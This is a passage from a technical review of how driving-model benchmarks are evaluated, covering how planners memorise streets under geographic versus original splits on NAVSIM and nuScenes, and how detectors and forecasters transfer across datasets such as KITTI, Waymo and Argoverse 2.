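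Adding depth prediction to two other auxiliary training tasks raised mAP on nuScenes from 59.2 to 61.5 on the original split and from 25.5 to 26.7 on new streets. The gain was smaller on new streets in absolute terms (1.2 points versus 2.3) but larger in relative terms (4.7% versus 3.9%).

A mapping model has to output the road itself, so remembering roads raises its score directly. The benefit to a planner, which outputs only a path, is less obvious and depends on how the benchmark scores that path.

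### How the PDM score works

The PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, comes from *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024). The planner being tested receives one recorded moment and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple controller then drives a simulated car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does. The planner cannot correct its path during those four seconds.

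The simulation produces five values between 0 and 1. The descriptions in the table follow the definitions in *CodeWAM* (2026).

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 1 without a collision, 0.5 after hitting an object that isn't a road user, 0 after hitting a road user |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface, otherwise 0 |
| EP, ego progress | distance covered along the route, relative to a reference planner |
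| TTC, time to collision | safety margin to other road users |
| C, comfort | smoothness of the ride |

The score for one scene is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12,

which researchers usually multiply by 100. A plan with 80% of the reference progress and full marks elsewhere scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 91.7. If it clips a traffic cone it scores 45.8, and if one wheel leaves the drivable surface it scores 0. A few centimetres can therefore decide between 91.7 and 0, and knowing exactly where the road ends is valuable.

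Researchers average the scene scores over the test set. *S2Planner* warns against putting the averaged parts into the formula instead. For a planner called DrivoR, that gives 92.5, while the true average is 93.7. The product of the averages is lower because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores zero can't lose more.

### Planners on streets they have not seen

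Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Discarding those scenes would leave little of the test set, so they split the data again by region. Their geographic split keeps all four cities (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore) in the training, validation and test sets, and reduces the overlap to 0.2%.

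They trained four planners, each once on the original split and once on the geographic one. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and LiDAR. Latent TransFuser (LTF), a related planner, uses only cameras, as does DrivoR, one of the highest-scoring planners on NAVSIM. Ego-MLP receives the car's own speed and past path but no sensor data, so it can't recognize a place.

Poh and colleagues compared two versions of each model, one trained on the original split and one on the geographic split, on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original version's training data may include other drives past the same spots, but the geographic version's does not. Comparing scores from each split's own test set would be misleading because the test sets differ. On those test sets, LTF loses only 0.3 points on the geographic split, and Ego-MLP gains 2.3.

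They also divided these scenes into 6,769 where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction and 1,172 where none had. In the table, a positive loss means the geographic version scored lower.

| Planner | Original training, PDMS | Geographic training, PDMS | Loss | Loss where a training drive passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
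| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are stronger evidence than the overall loss. The geographic training set has a different mix of cities, which could lower a planner's score even if memory played no part, and Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points suggests that it does. But a worse mix should lower scores everywhere, and the three planners with sensors lose almost nothing where no training drive had passed. The pattern also held for every pairing of the training seeds that Poh and colleagues tried.

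Training on a place helps about as much as training on the test scene itself. The versions of DiffusionDrive trained on the original and geographic sets differ by about 7 points on scenes found only in the original set, and by 6.9 points on new scenes at familiar places.

Most of the loss comes from scenes that score zero. Their share rises from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the average over the remaining scenes falls by at most 1.4 points. For DrivoR, about half of the loss comes from plans that leave the drivable surface by less than half a metre. In one Pittsburgh scene, the geographic versions of LTF and DiffusionDrive drove a few decimetres further left on a narrow road than the original versions, and the score fell from 98 to 0. Part of the measured loss is therefore due to how sharply the PDM score can drop after a small change in position.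 A few decimetres can also matter on a real narrow road, though not always as much as the score implies.

DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map, which shows more directly what they have memorized. Poh and colleagues scored the maps by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true roads overlap divided by the area that either one covers. About 65% of the map area is invisible to the cameras. DiffusionDrive's original version scores 0.654 for invisible road and 0.659 for visible road, so it predicts both almost equally well. The geographic version scores 0.480 for invisible road and 0.538 for visible road.

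However, map training doesn't cause the memory. Without it, DiffusionDrive still loses about 5.5 points on the geographic split and LTF's loss grows from 3.5 to 5.8 points (in one training run each), and DrivoR never had map training.

Poh and colleagues also retrained SparseDrive on nuScenes, using the geographic split by Lilja and colleagues. Its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%, but the two versions appear to have been tested on different scenes. Its object detection score also fell, from 0.418 to 0.328. A model is unlikely to need memorised streets to detect other cars, so some of the tenfold rise in collisions may come from harder scenes or a different training mix.

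### Memory of places in a comparison of methods

An inflated score does not necessarily mean an inflated gain. With m and b again standing for the scores of the model with the intervention and its baseline, and the subscripts o and g for original and geographic training,

(m_o − b_o) − (m_g − b_g) = (m_o − m_g) − (b_o − b_g).

The left side is the change in the gain, and the right side is the difference between the two models' losses. If both models lose the same amount on new streets, the gain doesn't change. It shrinks only if the model with the intervention loses more.

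The four planners lose different amounts. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrinks by about a third, from 6.4 points after original training to 4.2 after geographic training. Poh and colleagues conclude that differences between methods partly reflect how much each one benefits from memorized places.

Memory of places doesn't fully explain why DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrinks. The lead falls by about 2 points at familiar places and by about 3.5 elsewhere, where memory of the place can't be the reason. LTF's score at those other places improves with geographic training. Poh and colleagues trace that improvement to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. The geographic training set has roughly 50% more Singapore scenes than the original, so the city mix probably accounts for some of the lost lead.

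DrivoR is a cleaner example of the opposite effect. Its lead over DiffusionDrive grows from 5.7 to 8.3 points with geographic training. Nearly all of the increase comes from familiar places, where the lead grows by 2.9 points, compared with 0.4 elsewhere. The original split understated DrivoR's advantage because DiffusionDrive relied more on familiar streets. An overlap can therefore make a good method look worse as well as better, and it is hard to predict which will happen without retraining both models.

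### Removing Pittsburgh from the training data

A different experiment had suggested the opposite. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) began by measuring how well a planner can score on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the car's position. These features describe the street but not the cars on it at that moment.

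| DrivoR's input, besides speed, acceleration and route command | PDMS |
|---|---|
| nothing | 72.9 |
| a detailed map | 86.6 |
| stored features from earlier drives | 91.1 |
| current camera images | 93.7 |

Knowledge of the street recovers 18.2 of the 20.8 points that the cameras add. This suggests that memorizing streets would raise a planner's score, but not that ordinary planners rely on memory, because this planner received the car's exact position, which NAVSIM doesn't normally provide. In a robustness test, a planner that can still recognize a street through blur or fog may therefore lose few points even if it can no longer detect the traffic.

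Löwens and colleagues then checked whether DrivoR had memorized its test locations. They retrained it without any scenes from Pittsburgh and tested it only there, on the benchmark's second version. That version uses an extended score, EPDMS, with additional terms for lane keeping, comfort, driving direction and traffic lights. As *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes, EPDMS does not penalize a rule violation if the human driver committed it too. The planner first gets a recorded scene and then, in a second stage, artificial views of the same scene from nearby positions, rendered from a 3D reconstruction.

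DrivoR scored 39.0 when Pittsburgh was in its training data and 42.7 when it wasn't. Löwens and colleagues also found no drop in simulation on Bench2Drive, where removing two towns from training changed the driving score in those towns from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorizing locations is unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance.

Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with recorded scenes only. On NAVSIM's standard test, removing Pittsburgh from training lowered DiffusionDrive's Pittsburgh score from 85.8 to 75.0 and LTF's from 79.4 to 68.8, about 11 points each. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points, and no planner lost more than 0.6 in the other cities. They found even larger drops on the recorded first stage of the test that Löwens and colleagues had used.

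| Pittsburgh experiment on NAVSIM's second version | Löwens and colleagues | Poh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planners with sensors | DrivoR | DiffusionDrive, LTF |
| Training data left without Pittsburgh | about 80% | 91% |
| Test scenes | recorded and re-rendered | recorded only |
| Other traffic | reacts to the car | repeats the recording |
| EPDMS with and without Pittsburgh in training | 39.0 and 42.7 | DiffusionDrive 68.3 and 48.9; LTF 62.3 and 46.4 |

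The two experiments differ in every row, so the disagreement has several possible explanations. DrivoR might memorize less than the other two planners, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it lost 9.1 points at familiar places in Pittsburgh on the geographic split. Re-rendering may matter more. The artificial views show the street from positions where no car drove, with small visual flaws, so a planner might fail to recognize a place that it would recognize in a real image. Both versions of DrivoR would then be driving without useful memory, and their scores would be similar. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't account for the Bench2Drive result, where training and test images come from the same simulator.

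Both teams say they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, but one kept about 80% of the scenes and the other 91%, so they may have started from different data or removed different scenes.

Much of this could be resolved with little extra work. Löwens and colleagues already have DrivoR trained with and without Pittsburgh, so they could score both versions on recorded scenes alone without further training. A large drop there would suggest that re-rendering explains the disagreement. Running LTF on the re-rendered views would also test this explanation, but DiffusionDrive can't be run on them because they have no LiDAR data. Until then, the evidence for memory is good on recorded scenes, where most published NAVSIM scores come from, and unsettled on re-rendered ones.

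### RoCA between Boston and Singapore

Unlike these experiments, *RoCA* tests an intervention meant to help in new places, an extra term in a planner's training loss. The test uses the two cities of nuScenes.

The added term comes from a codebook of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, a statistical model called a Gaussian process compares the planner's internal features with the codebook entries and combines the paths of the most similar ones. The training loss pulls the planner's path towards this combined path, more strongly where the Gaussian process has lower uncertainty. The planner doesn't need the codebook after training, so it runs as fast as before.

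The researchers trained two planners, VAD-T and SparseDrive-S, in one city and tested them in the other without further adjustment. Each cell gives the result without the added term, then with it.

| Planner and measure | Standard split, both cities | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T, path error (m) | 0.91, 0.76 | 1.245, 1.178 | 1.157, 1.006 |
| VAD-T, collisions (%) | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.430, 0.211 | 0.224, 0.198 |
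| SparseDrive-S, path error (m) | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.904, 0.791 | 1.014, 0.886 |
| SparseDrive-S, collisions (%) | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.174, 0.154 | 0.241, 0.156 |

The added term helps in all eight comparisons between cities, so its benefit isn't limited to familiar streets, but the size of the benefit varies. The paper highlights the largest improvement, a halving of VAD-T's collision rate in Singapore. When the training and test cities are swapped, the same planner's rate falls by only 12%. These rates are also based on few collisions. If Singapore supplies about 45% of the roughly 6,000 validation samples, as it does of the whole dataset, the halving is a change from about 12 collisions to 6.

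For SparseDrive-S, the path error falls by 11 and 13 centimetres between cities but only by 2 on the standard split. This may be because the baseline already does well on streets it was trained on, which leaves little to improve. A team that tested only on the standard split might have dropped a useful method.

The rise in the baseline's error between cities has more than one cause. A planner trained in Boston alone has only about half the training data, none of it from left-hand traffic, and is tested on different scenes. Comparing the planner with and without the added term is still fair, because the same differences apply to both versions.

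Further training on local data can reduce error more than the added term does. Training SparseDrive-S further on labelled Singapore data reduces its path error there from 0.904 to 0.544 metres, while the added term alone reduces it to 0.791. For VAD-T, the added term gives the lower error, 1.178 metres without any Singapore data, compared with 1.193 from further training. Combining the two gives the lowest error for both planners, 0.492 metres for SparseDrive-S and 0.946 for VAD-T.

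### What stays the same in a new city

*RoCA* tested blurred and dark images on the standard validation set, where about four-fifths of the samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, by Lilja and colleagues' count. The lower collision rate under motion blur therefore mostly reflects performance on blurred images of familiar streets. The city tests used undamaged images. Researchers could use the existing models to test whether the gain also holds for blurred images of unfamiliar streets.

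Even that combination would leave the equipment unchanged, because the nuScenes cars in Boston and Singapore carry the same sensors. Tests between these cities therefore can't show whether an intervention works only because it suits one camera's colours or the height of the horizon in its pictures. The vehicle may matter too. The odd LTF result in Singapore came from about ten drives by a single vehicle, though Poh and colleagues couldn't establish whether the vehicle was the cause.

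A geographic split can also reveal that a planner has memorized a faulty label. In one NAVSIM scene, the cameras show drivable ground that the official map leaves out. The planners trained on the original split left it out too, evidently because they had learned the map of that spot, while those trained on the geographic split included it. But a geographic split can't expose a labelling rule that applies in every city in the dataset, such as whether a car park counts as drivable, because a planner learns the rule in one city and is scored by the same rule in the next. Another dataset may use a different rule.

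## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Cross-dataset transfer tests the weights claim directly, because the camera, car and labelling rules change along with the places. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Villarreal and colleagues tested their steering models this way, so the evidence comes from models that detect objects, label maps, forecast traffic or plan paths.

### Reading a transfer table

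In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PointRCNN, a LiDAR-based car detector, separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five. They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. A predicted 3D box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above 0.7. Rows are training datasets and columns are test datasets.

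| AP in 3D, moderate difficulty | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

The diagonal holds the usual benchmark results, with training and test data from the same dataset. The 20 off-diagonal entries are transfer results, and each is lower than the diagonal entry in its column.

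Comparing detectors on the same test set (down a column) is safer than comparing one detector's scores across test sets (along a row). The detector trained on nuScenes scores higher on Waymo (30.8) than on nuScenes (21.2) because Waymo is an easier test, with about ten times as many laser points on each car. On Waymo, it scores 37.1 points lower than the detector trained on Waymo.

### Two tables for one intervention

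A single transfer table describes models, not an intervention. To evaluate an intervention, researchers need one table with it and one without. If m(A, B) is the score with the intervention after training on A and testing on B, and b(A, B) is the baseline's score, then

transferred gain = m(A, B) − b(A, B), for A ≠ B.

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) provides the numbers for such a comparison. Its experiments tested a general object detector with and without changes that other researchers had made for finding pedestrians, including different template boxes, enlarged images and a finer feature grid. The gain from these changes can be calculated in the same way as the gain from a robustness intervention, although they weren't meant as one. The score is a miss rate, the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms.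 Lower is better, so an improvement is a negative gain.

| Training → test | Without the changes | With the changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons → CityPersons | 24.1 | 15.4 | −8.7 |
| Caltech → Caltech | 12.2 | 8.7 | −3.5 |
| CityPersons → Caltech | 17.6 | 21.1 | +3.5 |
| Caltech → CityPersons | 52.4 | 46.9 | −5.5 |

The changes improve the detector when it is trained and tested on the same dataset, whether CityPersons or Caltech. But when it is trained on CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in and around Germany, and tested on Caltech, a dataset from Los Angeles, the changes make it worse. Hasan and colleagues take this as a sign that the design is biased towards its home dataset. When the detector is trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, however, the changes still help, and by more than they do when it is trained and tested on Caltech. A team that ran only one of the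 two transfer tests could have concluded either that the gains transfer or that they don't, depending on which test it ran.

Ranking interventions by how little performance drops from the home dataset to the new one can be misleading, as it can with drops from clean to corrupted images. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) took models that forecast road users' paths, trained them on Waymo and tested them on Argoverse 2. One intervention was to train on the movements of all road users in a scene instead of only the one scored by the benchmark. The errors below are average distances between the true path and the best of six forecasts. The two "without" rows are calculated from the published increases and percentages.

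| Trained on Waymo, error in metres | On Waymo | On Argoverse 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, without | 0.395 | 0.744 | 0.349 |
| QCNet, with | 0.344 | 0.695 | 0.351 |
| EP, without | 0.370 | 0.680 | 0.310 |
| EP, with | 0.359 | 0.611 | 0.252 |

Yao and colleagues describe QCNet as less robust with the intervention because its error increases by 102% on the other dataset, instead of 88%. But the intervention lowers its error on Argoverse 2 by 4.9 centimetres, almost the same improvement as on Waymo. For EP, their own much smaller model, the intervention lowers error by 1.1 centimetres on the dataset it was trained on and by 6.9 centimetres on the other.

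### Matching the datasets first

Two datasets rarely fit the same model without some conversion. The usual steps leave part of each difference in place.

| Difference | Usual alignment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Camera field of view | crop the wider image, adjust the calibration | camera height, lens, lost side view |
| LiDAR density | thin the denser scan | scan pattern, mounting position |
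| Label classes | keep only the shared classes | different rules within a class |
| Box conventions | convert to one format and origin | how tightly labellers drew the boxes |
| Steering units | convert to the curvature of the path | delays and logging errors |
| Frame rate and time span | resample, shorten to a common length | where in the recording the manoeuvre occurs |
| Side of the road | mirror images and paths | reversed signs, different road design |

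For example, cropping Honda's 80-degree view to Waymo's 50 degrees keeps the central 56% of the image width, since tan 25° / tan 40° = 0.56. Frame rate matters because a model may take a fixed number of past frames. Five frames span two seconds at nuScenes's two labelled frames per second but only 0.4 seconds at ten. Without resampling, traffic filmed at ten frames per second would appear to move at a fifth of its speed to a model trained on nuScenes.

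Steering angles need the most care. A car's path curvature κ (one divided by the bend's radius) depends roughly on its wheelbase L, its steering ratio r and its steering-wheel angle s:

κ = tan(s / r) / L.

On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 15 needs a steering-wheel angle of about 48 degrees. A car with a wheelbase of 3 metres and a steering ratio of 18 needs about 62 degrees. A model trained on the first car would therefore be 14 degrees off on the second, even if it estimated the bend's curvature perfectly, and would miss three of the six tolerances used in mean accuracy. Dividing Waymo's turning rate by speed also gives curvature. Without conversion to curvature, a transfer test among the four steering datasets would partly measure differences between steering systems.

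Researchers also choose how similar to make the two datasets. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tests a nuScenes-trained planner on 465 German recordings, 2.58 hours in total, after selecting six cameras and processing the recordings to resemble nuScenes. The result applies to a car with a similar sensor layout. Cropping images or resampling frames keeps the test fair, because an operator can do both before the first drive. Using labels or measurements of objects from the new place is adaptation, and the baseline should receive the same information.

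Aligning the datasets' time windows can also create a gap between them. Models normally see 1.1 seconds of past movement and predict the next 8 seconds on Waymo, but see 5 seconds and predict 6 on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues used 5 seconds of past and 4.1 seconds of future for both. Both datasets overrepresent scenes with hard-to-predict events, such as sudden braking. The extra 3.9 seconds of history on Waymo may already include the braking, so the model would no longer have to predict it. Waymo would then be an easier test and worse training data for Argoverse 2.

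This matters for the study's most surprising result, that models trained on the larger Waymo dataset generalized worse. The table shows the error of the most likely forecast from EP with the intervention.

| Error in metres | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 1.161 | 1.139 |
| Trained on Waymo | 1.464 | 0.821 |

The Argoverse-trained model does no worse on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, while the Waymo-trained model does 78% worse on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo. But on each test set, the model trained on the other dataset trails the one trained on the same dataset by a similar amount, 0.303 metres on Argoverse 2 and 0.318 metres on Waymo. For this model, most of the asymmetry therefore comes from Waymo being the easier test. Yao and colleagues suggest the change in task difficulty and Waymo's lower measurement noise as possible explanations, but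 leave the question open.

### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

Wang and colleagues investigated why the KITTI-trained detector did so badly on Waymo. They had already converted all five datasets to KITTI's format. They had also replaced KITTI's difficulty levels, which partly depend on an object's height in pixels, with distance limits. The remaining differences included the LiDAR, the weather, the streets and the cars.

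The researchers first lowered the required overlap (IoU) between predicted and true boxes. With KITTI as the test set, detectors trained elsewhere performed about as well as the KITTI-trained one once the required IoU was below 0.4. These detectors were finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes. Next, the researchers gave each roughly correct box the true car's dimensions without changing its position or direction. The KITTI-trained detector's AP on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0, close to the Waymo-trained detector's 67.9. The Waymo-trained detector's AP on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6.

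The detectors had learned the typical car size in their training dataset. LiDAR captures a car from only one side, so the detector has to estimate how far the car extends. KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, where cars are smaller than in the American datasets. A small sizing error is enough to fail the test. A perfectly placed box that is 12% too small in every dimension has an overlap of 0.88³ = 0.68, just under the limit. Seen from above, where height doesn't count, the same box has an overlap of 0.88² = 0.77 and passes.

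Wang and colleagues corrected for car size by adding the difference in mean length, width and height between the two datasets to every labelled car in the training data. They scaled the laser points inside each box to match, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's AP on Waymo from 12.3 to 49.4. Adding the same difference directly to the detector's predicted boxes raised it only to 13.1, because the detector already adjusts its boxes somewhat to larger cars, so the full correction overshoots. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes instead raised AP to 55.3.

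Differences in car size explain only part of the gap. With true dimensions, the KITTI-trained detector still reaches only 54.3 on Lyft, compared with 65.5 for one trained on Lyft. The correction also requires the mean car size in the new place, which Wang and colleagues took from the test dataset's labels in the main experiment. They suggest using vehicle registrations or sales figures instead.

### The closed-gap percentage

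Adaptation results often appear as the share of the transfer gap that a method closes:

closed gap = (adapted − source-only) / (target-trained − source-only).

"Source-only" is the imported model before adaptation, and "target-trained" is a model trained on the new dataset itself. The formula has the same form as the recovery rate that Fang and colleagues use for corrupted images, and it also fails when the denominator is small. The table gives its values for the car-size correction to the KITTI-trained detector. "Easy" covers fully visible cars within 30 metres, and "hard" also includes partly hidden cars up to 70 metres away.

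| Test | Source-only | Adapted | Target-trained | Change | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, easy, from above | 45.2 | 84.6 | 90.1 | +39.4 | 88% |
| Waymo, easy, 3D | 11.9 | 53.3 | 85.3 | +41.4 | 56% |
| Waymo, hard, 3D | 12.6 | 49.4 | 67.7 | +36.8 | 67% |
| nuScenes, hard, 3D | 8.8 | 15.8 | 20.5 | +7.0 | 60% |
| nuScenes, 30 to 50 m, 3D | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | −2.2 | 550% |

In the last row, the formula gives 550% even though the correction halves the detector's precision. The target-trained detector scores slightly below the imported one, so the numerator and denominator are both negative.

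A less obvious problem is that a weaker target-trained detector raises the percentage of the gap closed. In the fourth row, a gain of 7 points on nuScenes closes about as much of the gap as 36.8 points on Waymo, because the target-trained detector is itself poor on nuScenes. Training that detector on fewer scenes can also raise the percentage. Wang and colleagues trained their Waymo detector on 12,000 of the 122,000 available training images. That was reasonable for keeping the datasets similar in size, but a detector trained on all the images would probably score higher, so the same gain would close less of the gap.

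The percentage is still useful when the gap is wide and the reference is strong, because it indicates how much collecting local data could add.

### Map views and LiDAR

*BEVal* (Diaz-Zapata, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared nuScenes with the Lyft dataset, later renamed Woven Planet. The models divide the 100 by 100 metre area around the car into half-metre cells and mark those that contain vehicles, people or drivable road. One model, LSS, uses only cameras. LAPT adds LiDAR distances to the camera features, and LAPT-PP also processes the laser points in a separate network branch.

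Woven Planet's LiDAR returns about 72,000 points per scan on average, and nuScenes's returns about 35,000. To align the datasets, the team divided each Woven Planet scan into 32 vertical and 1,500 horizontal sectors and kept one point from each, which lowered the average to 35,360. They also resized and cropped all images to the same dimensions, dropped sensors that only one dataset had, and kept only the three classes that both datasets label.

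The table gives the IoU for vehicle cells in per cent. The last two columns are for models trained on both datasets together.

| Training → test | nuScenes → nuScenes | Woven → nuScenes | Woven → Woven | nuScenes → Woven | Both → nuScenes | Both → Woven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 32.95 | 10.50 | 27.07 | 22.63 | 33.47 | 28.58 |
| LAPT | 47.03 | 22.30 | 57.98 | 37.18 | 48.55 | 58.32 |
| LAPT-PP | 53.10 | 10.46 | 71.37 | 14.10 | 52.48 | 70.57 |

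If the separate LiDAR branch counts as the intervention and LAPT as the baseline, the gain is 6.1 points on nuScenes and 13.4 on Woven Planet when models are trained and tested on the same dataset, but −11.8 and −23.1 when they are tested on the other one. The best model within each dataset is the worst in both transfer tests. Diaz-Zapata and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on LiDAR features, which is plausible. Equal point counts clearly didn't make the scans interchangeable, and LAPT, which uses the laser points only for distance, transferred best.

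Another of their conclusions is less convincing. They report that models trained to mark vehicles and road jointly lose less on the new dataset than models trained for one class, and infer that joint prediction makes models more stable. But the joint models often start from much lower scores on the dataset they were trained on, and their absolute scores are lower than those of the single-class models in 10 of the 12 transfer results. For instance, LAPT trained on nuScenes scores 37.18 for vehicles on Woven Planet when trained for vehicles alone and 16.05 when trained for both.

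### Different names for the same object

Sensor alignment can't fix differences in how datasets name classes. A detector that correctly locates a vehicle and calls it a "van" may still be marked wrong on a dataset that labels vans as "car". Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to measure how much such differences reduce performance. They trained the same detector separately on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Objects365, then tested each trained version on all four test sets.

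Every pair gets two scores. The closed-label score uses only classes whose names appear in both datasets. The open-label score first replaces each predicted class with the most similar class name in the test dataset, leaving the boxes unchanged. Similarity is measured with CLIP, a language-and-image model, and must be at least 0.6 for a class to be replaced. In the main results, this relabeling raises mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.012 to 0.036. Most transfer scores remain far below the home scores, so differences in class names seem to account for little of the loss.

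Two inconsistencies weaken this evidence. A second table in the paper gives an open-label gain of 0.25 from Objects365 to BDD100K, roughly ten times the gain in the main table. The direction of transfer is also unclear, because the main table's headings put training datasets in columns but the text puts them in rows. Cityscapes and BDD100K have scores of 0.275 and 0.025 in the two directions, so which of them is the useful training set depends on whether the headings or the text is correct. According to the abstract, the worst failures occur from driving data to everyday photographs, which is consistent with the headings, but the conclusion gives the opposite direction.

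The headings are probably right. If so, training on BDD100K, which includes night, rain and snow, prepares a detector for Cityscapes much better than training on Cityscapes prepares one for BDD100K, and training on the 365 classes of Objects365 works well on COCO's 80. Under either reading, transfer between two datasets can be good in one direction and almost useless in the other, so researchers should test both.

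### Predicting which transfers will work

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons for traffic forecasting in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, covering all 552 ordered pairs of 24 datasets. They resampled every dataset to ten frames per second and scored all forecasts at three seconds.

They also wanted to predict the results from the data. A network trained on all 24 datasets turns each road user's movements into 32 numbers, and each dataset then has a mean and a covariance, as in the FID measure that Shen and colleagues used for corruption strengths. But FID is the same in both directions. Westny and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which isn't. For a single number with a normal distribution in each dataset,

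KL(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q / σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_Q²) − 1/2,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose P is the test data, Q is the training data, and both have the same mean. If the training data vary twice as much as the test data, the divergence is 0.32. If they vary half as much, it is 0.81. This fits the intuition that varied training data prepare a model for a narrow test better than the reverse.

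Models transferred better when divergences were smaller, both unchanged and after further training on the new data. This could help a company choose its training data, but it doesn't predict whether a robustness intervention will transfer. Finding that out would require running each of the 552 tests with and without the intervention.

### Planners on nuScenes and Waymo

Papers on path planners now often include a "zero-shot" result, meaning a test on a dataset absent from training. The strongest recent one on Waymo comes from *SWIFT* (2026), which uses the Rater Feedback Score, a metric that compares a plan with paths people have rated. Its planner scores 7.78 on 478 Waymo scenes without training on Waymo data and 8.27 after further training on that data. Two general vision-language models score 5.40 and 5.59 without Waymo training, and several planners trained for the task score between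 7.9 and 8.1. The SWIFT planner therefore comes close to those planners without Waymo data, and training on that data adds about half a point. Poutine-Base, another planner in the same comparison, shows a similar difference, scoring 7.74 without Waymo data and 8.12 with it.

*SV-WAM* (2026) reports an average path error of 0.89 metres and a collision rate of 0.16% on nuScenes for a model that was not trained on that dataset. In the comparison in *CodeWAM*, the nuScenes-trained planners UniAD, GenAD and VAD-Base have errors of 1.03, 0.91 and 0.72 metres. But the way this error is computed varies between papers. UniAD's error is 0.95 metres under the standardized procedure in *RoCA*, so a difference of a few centimetres between papers is little evidence that one planner is more accurate than another.

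Many of these planners, including those in *CodeWAM* and *ForeDrive* (2026), were trained on NAVSIM. NAVSIM's recordings come from the nuPlan dataset, and both nuPlan and nuScenes cover Boston and Singapore, so nuScenes is less of a new test for these planners than it seems. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids the overlap by training only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes. Planner researchers could do the same with NAVSIM's Pittsburgh and Las Vegas scenes. Poh and colleagues found evidence that planners remember streets, so without this precaution, a NAVSIM-to-nuScenes result is good evidence of how a planner handles new cameras but weaker evidence of how it handles new places.

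Some claims rest on much less evidence. A model can do well on a few scenes even if its average performance is poor, but *4D-WAM* (2026) infers "strong zero-shot transfer" to Waymo from selected example scenes. *SUV* (2026) shows two private clips, with errors of 0.08 and 0.15 metres, and correctly calls them qualitative examples.

*DriveZero* (2026) uses a more demanding test, the HUGSIM simulator, which is built from KITTI-360, nuScenes, PandaSet and Waymo recordings. The planner steers in the simulator and has to deal with the results of its own errors, so staying close to a human's recorded path is not enough. Scores from the KITTI-360, PandaSet and Waymo scenes would be the most informative, since those datasets share no recordings with NAVSIM.

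These results are for whole planners. A planner may transfer well because of its size or its earlier training on internet images, even if its new component contributes nothing. To tell whether the component helps, researchers would have to run the same planner without it on the same new dataset, as *RoCA* does between cities.

### Winners at home and elsewhere

Transfer tests help in choosing between methods because the best method on the training dataset is not always the best on others. Hasan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. All numbers are miss rates in per cent.

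| Detector | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech | Caltech → Caltech | Caltech → CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| PRNet | 10.8 | 10.7 | — | — |
| CSP | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 |
| FRCNN, pedestrian version | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
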